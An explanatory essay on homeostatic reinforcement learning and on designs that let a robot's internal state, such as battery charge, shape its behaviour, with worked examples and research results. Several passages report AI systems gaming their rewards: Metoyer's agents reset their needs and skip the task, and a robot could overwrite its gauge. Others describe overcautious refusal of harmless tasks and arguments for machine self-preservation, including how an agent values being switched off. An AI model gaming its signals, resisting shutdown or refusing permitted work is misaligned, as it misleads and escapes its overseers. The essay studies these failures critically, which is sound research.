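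That delay can be long in a robot that executes its movements in chunks. If the software checks for permission only when it starts a new one-second chunk, a robot walking at 1.5 m/s can cover another 1.5 m before it begins to stop. If the low-level controller checks 50 times a second instead, that distance is at most 3 cm. In both cases, the robot needs additional distance to stop without falling.

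## Internal needs as the source of reward

Fast balance control, safety filters and a safe kneel all work on a robot without motives. Whether an agent needs drives of its own is disputed. Such drives would require a mechanism that turns the state of the body into a reason to act, and the most developed one comes from a theory of animal behaviour.

The psychologist Clark Hull argued in 1943 that food rewards a hungry rat because it reduces a drive. His theory dominated research on motivation for about two decades, then lost influence, partly because it could not explain why animals eat and drink before they lack anything. Keramati and Gutkin, in *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation* (2011), expressed the idea mathematically and combined it with reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer chooses the reward, such as one point for each delivered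 box, whereas in their theory, now called homeostatically regulated reinforcement learning, the reward follows from the agent's internal state.

### The drive and the reward

Suppose an agent has several internal quantities, each with a level h and a set point h*. Its drive is

D(H) = (sum of |h* − h|ⁿ)^(1/m)

H stands for the whole internal state, and n and m are exponents that the modeller chooses. The reward for an action is the fall in drive that it causes:

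r = D(before) − D(after)

Take an animal that regulates energy and water, with n = 4 and m = 2. If it is 6 units short of energy and 2 units short of water, its drive is √(6⁴ + 2⁴), or about 36.2. Three units of food halve the energy deficit and lower the drive to √(3⁴ + 2⁴), or about 9.8, so the meal earns 26.4. The same meal earns very different rewards in other conditions:

| Energy deficit | Water deficit | Drive before | Drive after | Reward for three units of food |
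|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 36.2 | 9.8 | 26.4 |
| 3 | 2 | 9.8 | 4.0 | 5.8 |
| 0 | 2 | 4.0 | 9.8 | −5.8 |
| 6 | 6 | 50.9 | 37.1 | 13.8 |

Food is worth more to a hungrier animal. This fits the finding that when each pellet takes more lever presses than the last, hungrier rats keep pressing for longer before they give up. When an agent's energy is already at the set point, the same food becomes a punishment because it raises its energy 3 units above that point. The agent therefore stops eating without a separate rule for stopping.

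The last row shows competition between needs. Severe thirst almost halves the reward for food, even though the food reduces the energy deficit by the same amount as before. Keramati and Gutkin point to similar effects in animals, such as hunger inhibiting sexual behaviour.

Larger meals bring more reward up to the set point, but with diminishing returns. The animal in the first row gets a reward of 26.4 for three units and 32.2 for six. Nine units overshoot the set point, and the reward falls back to 26.4.

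Diminishing returns also make the agent averse to risk. A coin toss between six units and nothing has an average reward of 16.1, much less than the reward for a certain three units. This caution can be a mistake when the animal needs five units to survive the night and only the gamble can save it. The certain meal still has the higher expected immediate reward, because the drive rises smoothly, with no sudden jump at the point of death.

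These effects depend on the exponents. For food to become more rewarding with hunger regardless of the other needs, n must be greater than m, and for needs to compete, m must be greater than 1. The 2011 paper prints the condition as m > n > 2, which doesn't fit its formula. With n = 3, m = 4 and no thirst, three units of food would earn a reward of 1.6 at a deficit of 6 and 2.3 at a deficit of 3, so food would become less rewarding as hunger grew.

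If both exponents are 2, the drive is the straight-line distance from the set point. An animal whose only unmet need is food would then get the same reward from a small meal no matter how hungry it was.

### Why collecting this reward regulates the body

A reinforcement learner usually values later rewards less than immediate ones. It multiplies a reward that arrives t steps from now by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. If the drive takes the values D₀, D₁, D₂ and so on, the total discounted reward is

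G = (D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

Each later drive appears twice. D₁, for example, appears as −D₁ and again as +γD₁, which together make −(1 − γ)D₁. Collecting the terms in this way gives

G = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The agent can't change D₀, the drive it starts with, so if γ is below 1, it can increase G only by reducing the discounted sum of later drives. Maximising this reward is therefore the same problem as staying close to the set points. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) proves this for any path that ends at the set point.

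The equation also limits the reward. Since a drive is never negative, G can't exceed D₀, the drive the agent began with.

If γ equals 1, the intermediate drives cancel and the total reward depends only on the first and last drives. Suppose one agent's drive goes from 10 straight to 0 and stays there for two more steps, while another's goes from 10 up to 20, back to 10 and then to 0. Without discounting, both agents earn 10. With γ = 0.9, the first still earns 10 but the second earns 7.1, because discounting shrinks the later rewards that would offset its initial loss. With γ = 0.99, a common choice in practice, the second earns 9.7. The best policy is still the one that regulates best, but a learner could easily miss such a small difference in reward.

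Real training runs also end, and *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) derives the equation for an episode of T steps. The last drive enters as −γ^(T−1)D_T, without the factor 1 − γ. This term equals what the agent would lose by holding that drive forever. An episode that ends with the battery low therefore scores as though the battery stayed low forever, while one that ends at the set point loses nothing by ending. This affects how such an agent values being switched off.

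The proof describes the best policy but not how an agent finds it. Since the reward for a meal depends on hunger, the agent has to learn the value of each action for every combination of internal and external state. A robot with 100 possible locations, ten levels of charge and ten levels of knee temperature has 10,000 combinations. Keramati and Gutkin concede that a table of these values soon becomes too large to learn in practice, so more complex agents need neural networks that can generalise from one combination to another.

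An agent that learned its habits in one internal state can also misapply them in another. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that animals correct for this crudely, by scaling the value of every habit with the total drive. A newly hungry animal would then work harder for water as well as for food. The correction is exact only if all the animal's needs have grown in the same proportion.

### Shivering before the cold

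Hull's theory had trouble with anticipation because an animal that acts early moves away from its set point and so increases its drive. Discounted reward can make this worthwhile. Suppose a bell warns an animal that its temperature will soon drop by l degrees. It can shiver now and warm itself by k degrees, so that the cold leaves it l − k degrees below normal instead of l. After one more step its temperature returns to normal. Its total reward is

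−(1 − γ)[D(k) + γD(l − k)]

With n = 4, m = 2 and temperature as the only need, the drive is the square of the deviation. If the temperature will drop by 2 degrees, an animal that waits has deviations of 0 and then 2, whose squares add up to 4. An animal that warms itself by 1 degree before the drop has deviations of 1 and then 1, whose squares add up to 2. The best response is to warm up by about half the coming drop.

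Anticipation also depends on the exponents. With n = m = 2 and only one need, the drive equals the deviation, which adds up to 2 degrees whether or not the agent warms up early. Discounting then slightly favours waiting, so the agent would not shiver at the bell.

*Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* shows a simulation of this task. The agent chooses whether to shiver in each of three situations: when nothing is happening, when the bell rings and when the cold arrives. Before learning, its temperature falls below the set point in every trial. After learning, it shivers at the bell but not when nothing is happening, and its temperature settles around the set point of about 35.5 °C.

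In a 1980 experiment, animals received a distinctive cue followed by an injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the cue without the ethanol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal. In a 2014 paper, Keramati and Gutkin modeled this experiment with 500 simulated agents. The agents learned the same response, and on average their simulated temperature also rose above normal when the ethanol didn't come.

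This matches the pattern well, but the test was easy. At the cue, the agents could only respond or do nothing, and one of these plainly led to a smaller deviation. The overshoot is more informative because it follows from the theory and would look like a malfunction to anyone who didn't know about the cue. Similarly, a warehouse robot that had learned to rest its knees before a ramp might stop for no visible reason once the job no longer included the ramp.

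### When the estimate of a need is wrong

An animal can't wait hours for digestion to show how valuable a meal was. Keramati and Gutkin therefore assume that the animal estimates from taste and smell how much the food will reduce the drive. In their model, this estimate determines the reward, while the actual nutrients change the internal state.

A 1969 experiment provides a test of the assumption that agents estimate the value of water from its taste. Thirsty animals had learned to peck a green key for water. The experimenters then switched the green key off and made a yellow key deliver water, by mouth for one group and directly into the stomach for the other. The first group started pecking the yellow key and later stopped as their thirst faded. The second group never started, although the water would have relieved their thirst just as well. Simulated agents behaved the same way because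 they estimated the value of water they could not taste as zero.

Estimates can also be too high. When Keramati and Gutkin added a fixed bonus for very palatable food, their simulated agents ate past the set point and settled above it. They show that, for some exponents, the bonus has the same effect as an agent underestimating how much energy it already has.

A robot's battery gauge raises the same problem. If the reward depends on a gauge that reads ten percentage points low, a robot that regulates the reading perfectly will keep the battery ten points above the intended level. If the gauge reads ten points high, the battery will stay ten points below that level, and the error will not show up in the reward.

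### What simulated agents have learned

An agent that learns only from experience might have to visit a dangerous state to discover that it is dangerous. Keramati and Gutkin tested this with an agent that started 30 units from its set point and could move one unit either way at each step. In a million steps, it never got more than 40 units from the set point. Among 100,000 agents that each took 1,500 steps, the largest deviation was 61. To reach an extreme state, an agent would have to take many steps outward before learning from any of them, which is very unlikely.

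The agents stayed within bounds even with no discounting, so although the proof needs discounting, a particular learner may regulate itself without it. But these agents could always step back toward their set point, whereas a robot's battery charge keeps falling further from its set point until the robot finds a charger.

The original theory also assumes that the internal state doesn't change while the agent does nothing. Under this assumption, an animal that reached its set point once could rest forever. *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues, 2021) removes the assumption by treating time as continuous and letting the agent's reserves change even when it does nothing. The link between reward and regulation still holds, with the natural logarithm of γ, which is negative, replacing −(1 − γ).

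Their agent lived in a closed two-dimensional space with four resources at fixed points. It grew tired when it moved and sometimes had to sleep. One neural network learned to predict how each action would change the agent's body and position, and a second learned to estimate the discounted sum of future drives. The agent usually chose the action it predicted would lead to the lowest drive and sometimes acted at random to explore. By the end of training, the second network estimated lower future drives near whichever resource the agent lacked, which shows that the agent had learned where to find each one. The evidence is four plots for a single trained agent, with no comparison to any other reward.

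Laurencon, Bhargava and colleagues (2024), in *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)*, tracked both levels in a simpler version with two resources, whose set points were 1 and 2. The agent started with very little of either. After 6,000 steps it was beginning to hold the first resource near its set point, and by 8,000 the second was approaching its set point too. In runs of 10,000 and 14,000 steps, both levels stayed close to their set points, even though 30 percent of the agent's actions were random.

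This study had no baseline either, and Laurencon and colleagues present it as a proof of concept. Early in training, both resources fell below zero, which they call a state of shock. The simulated agent recovered and went on learning, but a robot learning this way would have run out of power and stopped. To use this method on a real machine, engineers would have to train it in simulation first or add a fixed rule that sends it to the charger.

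Some evidence suggests that the choice of reward matters. In a 2021 study described by Laurencon and colleagues, Yoshida and others found that rewarding an agent only for capturing food did not produce homeostatic behaviour. A fixed reward for each item gives an agent no reason to stop when it has had enough.

Work with more realistic bodies is harder to assess. According to the review *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, a 2024 study by Yoshida and colleagues found that simulated agents learned whole-body movement as a side effect of having to reach food, and a 2024 preprint extended the approach to a real robot. The review, whose lead author is also Yoshida, gives no success rates or comparisons for either result. The results suggest that a reward based on internal needs can train a body to move, but not that it does so better than a reward for the task itself.

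### A larger test with mixed results

Metoyer ran the most thorough experiment of this kind, with 20 training runs in most conditions and predictions fixed in advance. The agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a small grid world called DoorKey. It earned a reward for reaching the goal and a homeostatic reward based on three artificial needs: to see new views, pick up an object and open or close a door. Each need grew at every step and fell when the agent did the relevant thing. The drive was the sum of the squared needs, so m was 1 and the needs did not compete.

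Metoyer trained the agents with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. In some runs, the agent also had an action that reset all its needs to zero but did not help it complete the task.

| Reward and available actions, DoorKey | Runs that learned the task |
|---|---|
| Task reward only | 11 of 20 |
| Task reward and needs | 20 of 20 |
| Task reward and needs, with a free reset action | 1 of 20 |
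| The same, with a charge of 0.01 per reset | 3 of 20 |
| The same, with a charge of 0.1 per reset | 20 of 20 |

These rows use the same training settings, and any needs grew at the same rate. Across all the settings Metoyer compared, agents learned the task in 2 of 80 runs with the free reset action and 71 of 80 without it. In a second grid world, the figures were 0 of 20 with the action and 20 of 20 without it.

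The agents with the reset action regulated their needs very well but almost never reached the goal. Their drive began each episode at 0.75 and averaged between 0.018 and 0.043 in later tests. Good regulation is therefore weak evidence that an agent is doing anything useful. A warehouse robot that could overwrite its own battery reading could similarly relieve its drive without recharging.

This outcome did not earn the most reward. The agents earned about 0.7 per episode, while the best route Metoyer found for each layout earned at least 1.46 by resetting the needs once or twice and then reaching the goal. The agents also acted almost at random and, in some settings, reset their needs less often than they would have by choosing actions at random. PPO failed to learn the task when the agents could always reset their needs with one action, so it would be misleading to say they discovered a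 clever shortcut.

Without the reset action, agents failed in another way when the needs grew quickly. Many repeatedly dropped the key and picked it up again, including 18 of 20 at a growth rate of 1/30 per step. At an even faster rate, agents that did this kept the need to pick things up low, but the other two needs stayed near their maximum and homeostatic reward was well below zero. By the equation for discounted reward, this is poor regulation as well as poor collection of reward, and a perfect learner would have avoided it.

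The loops depended on the task and the training settings. None persisted in the second grid world, and in DoorKey they disappeared when Metoyer turned off a routine step that rescales the learning signal. An engineer who tested the reward under only one configuration could easily have missed the problem or assumed it would always occur.

The improvement from 11 to 20 successful runs appears to come from rewarding the agent once for useful steps such as picking up the key, which a designer can do without any homeostasis. When Metoyer stopped the needs from growing back, agents first solved the task after a median of 283,424 steps, compared with 311,832 when the needs grew back, a difference that could be chance.

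The needs in Metoyer's experiment were also unlike hunger or battery charge, because an agent that neglected them could still move and see as well as before. The experiment tests the reward thoroughly but provides little evidence about an agent whose body fails when its needs go unmet. The paper is a single-author preprint, and 9 of its 23 hypotheses were not supported. Metoyer reports each of the nine, which makes the remaining results easier to trust.

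### What the designer still has to choose

The theory explains how to turn set points into rewards, but someone still has to supply the set points. Candia-Rivera notes that a designer would first have to define the machine's internal environment and how it interacts with the rest of the system. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* argues that homeostatic parameters aren't arbitrary because the agent's ability to keep functioning depends on them. This argument fits an animal's temperature, but it applies less well to machines, as the need to open doors in Metoyer's work shows.

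Physics constrains some of the choices. A knee motor, for example, overheats at a particular temperature. But the designer still has to decide how fast the drive should rise as the motor approaches that limit, and how much weight a hot knee should get relative to a low battery. Even the units matter, since the formula adds degrees to percentages. With n = 4, switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit without adjusting anything else would make the knee's contribution to the sum about 10.5 times as large, and the robot might start resting when it should be charging.

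The formula also treats too much and too little as equally bad. This suits body temperature, but a robot with a target charge of 80 percent would be punished for having 90 percent. Keramati and Gutkin mention a 1994 model by Hugues Bersini that punished an agent only when a quantity left a viability zone. That seems better suited to a battery, although the agent gets no warning from its reward until the charge has left the zone.

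Adding more needs makes learning harder. Laurencon and colleagues warn that a large number of internal variables could stop their algorithm from settling on a policy. Some researchers respond by giving each drive its own module.

Finally, the warehouse robot has to deliver boxes. Keramati and Gutkin's theory covers only rewards that correspond to a regulated quantity, so it doesn't cover a reward for deliveries. If the designers add one, maximising total reward no longer means minimising the drive. With γ = 0.99, running the drive 20 points higher for ten steps reduces the robot's discounted reward by only about 1.9 points, provided that it recovers afterwards. A box worth 5 points would outweigh that loss, even if the battery were already low. The designers could give the drive more weight, but a robot that puts its battery first may leave boxes on the loading bay when the truck departs.

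## Other ways an internal state can steer behaviour

Designers can also make a robot's behaviour depend on its battery charge without making charge the whole reward. The same battery reading then leads to different decisions.

Suppose twenty of the forty boxes are on the truck and the battery is at 15 percent. Loading each box uses one percentage point of charge, and the walk to the charger uses three. The robot can load twelve more boxes and still reach the charger, or load fifteen and collapse. The truck leaves in about a quarter of an hour and a charging trip takes nearly as long, so any box still in the bay when the robot goes to charge will miss the truck.

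### A penalty for low charge

The simplest design subtracts a penalty from the task reward. Candia-Rivera writes it as

r = r_task − λc

c measures how far the internal quantities are outside their viability ranges, and λ sets how much weight that gets relative to the task. Suppose the battery's range starts at 20 percent and c is the number of percentage points the charge is below that. The robot receives the penalty after each point of charge it uses, and scoring stops when the truck leaves.

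| Plan | 10 per box, λ = 0.5 | 10 per box, λ = 1.2 | 25 per box, λ = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the charger now | −10.5 | −25.2 | −25.2 |
| Load 12 boxes, then go | 22.5 | −114 | 66 |
| Load 15 boxes and collapse | 52.5 | −84 | 141 |

With λ at 0.5, the robot scores best by working until it collapses. Raising λ to 1.2 makes leaving for the charger at once the best plan. But if a manager marks the boxes as urgent and their value rises to 25, collapsing is the best plan again. The designers could keep applying the penalty while the robot lies on the floor, and within four more steps this would cancel the advantage of collapsing. Even then, loading twelve boxes and reaching the charger with no charge left would score higher than leaving at once.

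Candia-Rivera suggests that this kind of reward may stop task success from compensating for severe internal instability. The table shows that it does so only while the task reward is small enough. The claim would hold if the penalty grew without limit as the robot neared its last three points of charge, because no finite reward could outweigh it.

An overseer will have trouble predicting what a robot trained this way will do. The value of λ is in the training code, but the charge at which the robot leaves also depends on what a box is worth. Someone in the loading bay can see only that the robot keeps loading boxes.

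### A limit that no reward can outweigh

*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) offers a biological argument for a different design. It describes a minimal organism that regulates its temperature, acidity and water balance, and treats each as a constraint to satisfy instead of a quantity to maximise. The paper accepts that a formula can combine several drives into a single reward. It objects to treating a drive as something to maximise, because a cell at the right acidity gains nothing from pushing its acidity further.

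A penalty that falls to zero inside the viability range has that form too. A hard constraint also gives the limit priority over task reward, because the software removes every action that would break the limit before it compares the task rewards of the rest.

For the warehouse robot, the limit could be 5 percent charge, which covers the three points needed for the walk plus a margin of two. The robot would load ten more boxes before leaving to charge, whether a box was worth 10 or 1,000. Under a fixed rule to charge at 15 percent, it would leave those ten boxes unloaded.

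The constraint depends on an accurate estimate of how much charge the walk will use. If a pallet blocks the aisle and the detour takes six percentage points of charge, the robot collapses on the way. Constraints can also conflict. At 5 percent charge with an overheated knee, one limit requires the robot to walk and the other requires it to rest, so the designer has to rank them in advance. A robot that learns a limit during training may also break it in unfamiliar conditions, which is a reason to enforce the limit with separate software.

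This design is the easiest to oversee because a manager can read the limit, check it against the log and know before the shift when the robot will stop.

### The same deficit can produce caution or risk

An internal state can also change how the robot chooses among actions without changing what it gets rewarded for. Candia-Rivera's version uses a "temperature", which has nothing to do with heat. The probability of each action is proportional to

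exp(Q/τ)

where Q is the action's expected value and τ is the temperature. At a low τ the robot nearly always takes the action with the highest value, and at a high τ its choices are more random. The internal state sets τ.

Designers can make a worsening internal state lower τ, which Candia-Rivera calls conservative regulation, or raise it, which he calls active-search regulation. With active-search regulation, a robot low on charge explores more. Candia-Rivera cites biological support for both, so the biological evidence doesn't show which one a robot should use.

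Suppose the robot assigns a value of 6 to loading the next box, 5 to going to its usual charger, and 3 to looking for a closer one.

| Setting | Load the next box | Go to the charger | Look for a closer one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative, τ = 0.25 | 98.2% | 1.8% | under 0.1% |
| Normal, τ = 1 | 70.5% | 25.9% | 3.5% |
| Active search, τ = 4 | 44.4% | 34.6% | 21.0% |

The "conservative" robot is the one most likely to keep working as its battery drains, because Q, as Candia-Rivera writes it, depends on the external situation and the action but not on the internal state. A lower temperature only makes the robot more likely to choose the action it already valued most. If the values accounted for the battery and ranked going to the charger highest, the robot would go there 98.2 percent of the time under the conservative setting. The modulator therefore produces caution only if another part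 of the design already gives the cautious action the highest value.

The online essay *Hedonic Loops and Taming RL* describes another kind of modulator. It argues that the brain changes the weight of different objectives according to bodily need, much as an industrial controller adjusts a valve. If low charge halved the weight on deliveries, the value of loading a box would fall from 6 to 3, and going to the charger would rank first. This reorders the robot's options, which a change in temperature does not do.

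Both kinds are hard to detect by watching the robot. An observer who doesn't know τ can't tell whether a robot wandering away from the bay has a fault, is looking for a charger or has made an unlikely random choice. To tell these apart, the observer would need a log of the internal state and the setting it produced at each decision.

### The interoceptive machine framework

Candia-Rivera's interoceptive machine framework combines these ideas in three modules. The homeostatic module keeps internal quantities within their ranges. The allostatic module forecasts the robot's likely actions over a fixed period and adds up warning signs, such as closeness to a limit or growing uncertainty, giving less weight to later ones. If the robot had twenty boxes left and 15 percent charge, the module would forecast an empty battery, and the robot could become more cautious before it broke any limit.

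The third module, which he calls enactive, rewards exploration that gives the robot information about its surroundings or its own body. For example, the robot might lift a heavier box to learn how much charge that takes. This makes sense on a full battery but not at 15 percent, so the framework reduces the reward for exploring when the predicted strain on the body is high.

Each module scores the available actions, and the robot takes the one with the highest weighted total. The weights add up to 1 and shift with the robot's condition. Candia-Rivera says that the homeostatic module imposes hard constraints, but a weighted sum can't guarantee that they hold. With weights of 0.8 for homeostasis and 0.2 for exploration, the robot would still take a dangerous action if its exploration score were high enough. A hard constraint would have to remove dangerous actions before the modules scored them.

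He also describes how such a system could go wrong. The agent can start treating its internal signals as targets, improving its own readings while its work gets worse. Metoyer's simulated agents, which kept resetting their needs and rarely reached the goal, are a simple case. Strong aversive signals can also make an agent keep refusing, deferring or giving up on harmless tasks.

Candia-Rivera gives the example of an assistant that guides a person with dementia through daily tasks and treats the person's estimated confusion as one of its internal variables. When it predicts that the interaction will break down, it simplifies its instructions, slows down or postpones the task. This could be considerate, but the assistant could also keep estimated confusion low by asking very little of the person. If it postpones tasks too readily, the person may miss a meal.

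His remedies are to tie internal signals to outside rules, limit their strength, separate monitoring from action and audit the system for signs that it is optimising its own readings. He wants the signals to act as regulatory inputs, not as independent objectives. This is hard to reconcile with his account of the homeostatic module, which makes estimates of the internal state "a primary reward signal". A designer who followed the remedies strictly would remove much of that module's reward and keep the limits and modulators.

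Candia-Rivera calls the framework conceptual, and it is untested. He predicts a benefit from combining the modules and proposes experiments that compare the full system with versions lacking one or two of them, but he reports no results.

### Hormones and facial expressions

Some researchers have given agents artificial versions of hormones, which affect many parts of the body at once and fade over time. In *Hedonic Value*, Cos, Cañamero and colleagues simulated an agent with drives for hunger, fatigue and curiosity. Their artificial hormone controls when the agent learns. A sudden change in an internal quantity, as after a meal, triggers a surge of the hormone, which makes the agent calculate a reward and update its behaviour.

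With a single need, the reward is the reduction in the drive divided by the drive that remains, multiplied by a factor that favours scarce resources. Before the scarcity factor is applied, a meal that lowers hunger from 0.9 to 0.7 gives a reward of 0.29, and one that lowers it from 0.3 to 0.1 gives a reward of 2. The better-fed agent therefore gets seven times the reward for the same reduction in hunger, whereas in Keramati and Gutkin's theory the hungrier animal gets the larger reward.

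The agent still learned to look after itself in all three simulated worlds, with 20 runs in each condition. Where objects were plentiful and each could serve any need, it took an average of 11 actions to go from a random internal state to a satisfied one, the minimum possible. Where objects were rare and each served only one need, it took 26. In the easy world, the agent chose at random a fifth of the time, but its choices still matched its strongest drive 72 percent of the time after training, up from 20 percent at the start, so someone who could read the three drives could have predicted most of its actions.

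A hormone of this kind would affect what the warehouse robot learns after charging, not what it does at 15 percent charge. If the battery filled too gradually to trigger a surge, the robot might never learn that charging helps.

A designer could instead use a single hormone-like signal to slow the robot's walk, reduce its maximum load and make it respond more readily to chargers. The risk is that the signal persists after the robot has recharged. With a half-life of ten minutes, more than half of it would remain after a nine-minute charge, and the robot would go back to work with a full battery but still walk slowly. A supervisor couldn't tell why from the battery display.

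An agent can also show its internal state to people, whose responses can help regulate it. Kismet, a robot head that Cynthia Breazeal built at MIT in the late 1990s, had drives for company, stimulation and rest, and emotion-like states that moved its ears, eyebrows and lips. If someone waved a toy too close to it, Kismet looked distressed and drew back, and people tended to respond by giving it more room.

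The robot might similarly droop its head at 15 percent charge to show warehouse staff why it has slowed down. But the expression is another output that someone has to design, and it can be wrong or out of date. Candia-Rivera warns that presenting machines in human terms can lead people to trust them more than their reliability justifies. A plain battery light is less likely to have this effect.

### A separate learner for each need

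All the designs so far have a single decision-maker. In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) gave each need its own learner. Their simulated agent moved around a grid with four resources, each concentrated in a different place. Its inputs were the squares around it and its four internal levels, which fell a little with every step. Each level started at 0.5 and had a set point of 5, and the agent had a single run of 30,000 steps in which to learn.

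The single-learner agent used one neural network to estimate the value of each move, with a reward based on the combined drive. The modular agent had four networks that received the same information, but each learned from a reward based on only one internal level. The agent added up their estimates for each move and usually took the move with the highest total. Both agents had about 1.09 million adjustable parameters. The researchers chose a discount factor that suited the single learner.

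The modular agent needed far less random exploration. The single learner improved with a longer initial period of random moves, up to 10,000 steps, while the modular agent matched or beat the best single learners with almost no such period. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that each module's actions provide exploration for the others. For example, when the thirst module takes the agent to water, the hunger module receives observations from a new place. The modular agent also reached stable levels sooner.

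Another test used 50 agents of each type. Halfway through, the researchers fixed one internal level at 20, far above anything the agents had experienced. The modular agents kept their other three levels steady, while the single learners' levels were disturbed and didn't clearly recover.

Part of this difference probably comes from the competition between needs in the combined drive. If three levels are each one unit off and the fourth is at its set point, correcting one of the three earns a reward of 0.32. With the fourth level stuck 15 units off, the same correction earns 0.0022, about 140 times less. A module's reward for it is 1 in both cases. The 2022 experiment didn't test a single learner that received the sum of the four separate rewards, so it can't show how much of the robustness came from having separate networks.

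A later paper from the same group, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), extended the comparison to a variety of environments. Modular agents again explored without added randomness, coped better with change, and still regulated themselves well as the number of needs increased. The paper attributes these advantages to the exploration and to more efficient internal representations. All of this evidence comes from simulation.

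Adding up the estimates can also produce bad decisions. Mahajan and Seymour (2025), in *Composing the value signal for dopamine-mediated learning*, give an example with two juices and two successive choices. If both juices matter equally, going left first is worth 3.5 and going right first is worth 4.5. The summed estimates are 5 for both, so the agent has no preference. Each learner's estimate is calculated as if the second choice will follow the route to that learner's juice, but the agent can take only one route.

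Mahajan and Seymour propose penalising learners for departing from a default behaviour and combining their estimates by a different rule. They prove that this combination is optimal, but the proof assumes a reward that blends the two juices by the same rule rather than adding them. Mahajan (2025) also reports, in *Safe Learning in Humans and Machines*, that combining several value functions to make exploration safer creates a trade-off with efficiency.

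The warehouse robot might have learners for charge, knee temperature and deliveries:

| Learner | Load the next box | Go to the charger | Rest the knee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | −4 | 8 | −1 |
| Knee temperature | −3 | −1 | 3 |
| Deliveries | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | −1 | 7 | 2 |

The robot goes to charge. If urgent boxes triple the delivery learner's estimates, loading scores 11 and the robot stays, so a large task reward can outweigh a low battery, just as it can with a penalty. But an overseer can see from the log which learner prevailed and by how much.

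### Set points as predictions

Active inference, a theory from neuroscience, describes perception and action as two ways of reducing the mismatch between what an agent predicts and what it senses. A designer can build a set point into an agent based on this theory as a prediction about the agent's own body. The warehouse robot would predict that its battery is well charged and act to make that true.

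The mathematics uses surprise, the negative logarithm of the probability that the agent's model gives to an observation. If the model expects a charge of 60 percent with a standard deviation of 15 points, a charge of 15 percent adds

(60 − 15)² / (2 × 15²) = 4.5

to the surprise. With a standard deviation of 30, it adds only 1.1. In this simple case, the set point works as a penalty on the squared deviation, and the standard deviation does the job of λ. Forty boxes on the truck would be another prediction, and a confident enough prediction about the boxes could outweigh the one about the battery.

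The theory differs from a penalty more in how it handles information. An agent that plans by active inference also values actions that reduce its uncertainty, so the robot might check whether the charger is free before giving up on the truck. *Awareness of being* simulates an agent that learns to predict its own energy along with its surroundings. In the simulation, food moves around, and a cue at a fixed place briefly reveals where it is. A detour to the cue supplies no energy but can save a long search.

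An agent can also remove a mismatch without fixing the underlying problem. In versions of the theory where the set point is also the agent's expectation, the robot can respond to a low battery reading by charging or by discounting the reading. Suppose it expects 60 percent charge, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and assumes that its gauge's error has a standard deviation of 20 points. If the gauge reads 15 percent, the robot estimates its charge at 51 percent and keeps loading boxes. If it assumes a standard deviation of 2 points for the gauge instead, it estimates 16.7 percent. Versions that keep preferences separate from beliefs avoid this problem.

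Candia-Rivera chose separate modules over a single active-inference model partly to make oversight easier. He argues that transparency and module-by-module verification are hard to guarantee when one quantity governs perception, action and learning. An inspector would need the gauge reading, the robot's estimate of its charge, and the model's confidence in each of its predictions.

### The six designs compared

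Every design in the table uses a reading or an estimate of the battery's charge, so a faulty gauge can cause errors in all of them.

| Design | What the internal state changes | The robot at 15 percent | Main way it fails | What an overseer can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | The reward, during training | Leaves or works until it collapses, depending on what a box is worth | A large task reward buys a dangerous deviation | Little: the weight alone doesn't give the stopping point |
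| Hard constraint | Which actions are available | Loads ten more boxes, then leaves | A wrong estimate, or two limits that conflict | Most: the limit is readable in advance |
| Modulator | How random the choices are, or how much each objective counts | Becomes cautious or searches, depending on the wiring | Commits the robot more firmly to a bad choice | Little, unless the log records the setting |
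| Hormone-like signal | When the agent learns, or several behaviours at once | Slows down and carries less | The signal outlasts the need, or never triggers | Little, unless the robot displays it |
| Separate learners | Each learner's estimate of every action | Goes to charge, unless the boxes are urgent | Learners count on later choices they won't control | Much: the log shows which learner prevailed |
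| Active inference | The mismatch between predicted and sensed charge | Charges, checks the charger or discounts the gauge | An overconfident expectation overrides the reading | Little, without the model's estimates and confidence |

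## The case for giving machines needs of their own

In all six designs, engineers choose the internal quantity and decide how it affects the robot. A more ambitious proposal is to build machines whose ability to function is at risk, so that keeping themselves intact becomes the basis for everything else they do. Supporters expect such machines to be more capable, and some expect them to care about others.

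Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, observe that researchers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals without asking whose goals they are. Their argument has three premises:

1. A machine with no goal of preserving itself pursues goals that belong to somebody else.
2. A body that can come to harm gives a machine its own reason to judge events as good or bad.
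3. Signals that do the work of feelings would improve the machine's behaviour across a range of environments.

Man and Damasio propose machines with soft bodies and embedded sensors. Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* gives the example of a robot that detects a cut in its skin and starts a repair, whereas a paper cut would not threaten a metal robot. Man and Damasio expect a robot concerned with its survival to solve problems that nobody programmed it for and to discover its basic goals and values for itself. They expect this partly because they think high-level thinking grew out of the resources that organisms evolved for homeostasis.

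### Ownership and vulnerability

The premise about ownership is hard to defend for a machine. An engineer installs a robot's goal of self-preservation just as she installs its goal of loading boxes. Man and Damasio could answer that physics, not the engineer, determines whether a motor survives overheating. But the engineer still decides how much work the robot should give up to protect the motor. A goal's origin doesn't settle who owns it, though, because people's will to live came from evolution and is still theirs.

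Self-preservation also does not determine most of a robot's other goals. A robot can keep its battery full and its knees cool without ever loading a box. A warehouse manager wants the boxes on the truck, so in that setting it is an advantage that someone else sets the robot's goals.

A vulnerable machine also needs sensors, and some mechanism that turns their readings into preferences, before it can judge anything to be good or bad. A bridge can rust, for example, but it doesn't judge rust to be bad. The mechanism can also work without vulnerability. Metoyer's simulated agents acted on a need to open doors even though neglecting it did them no harm.

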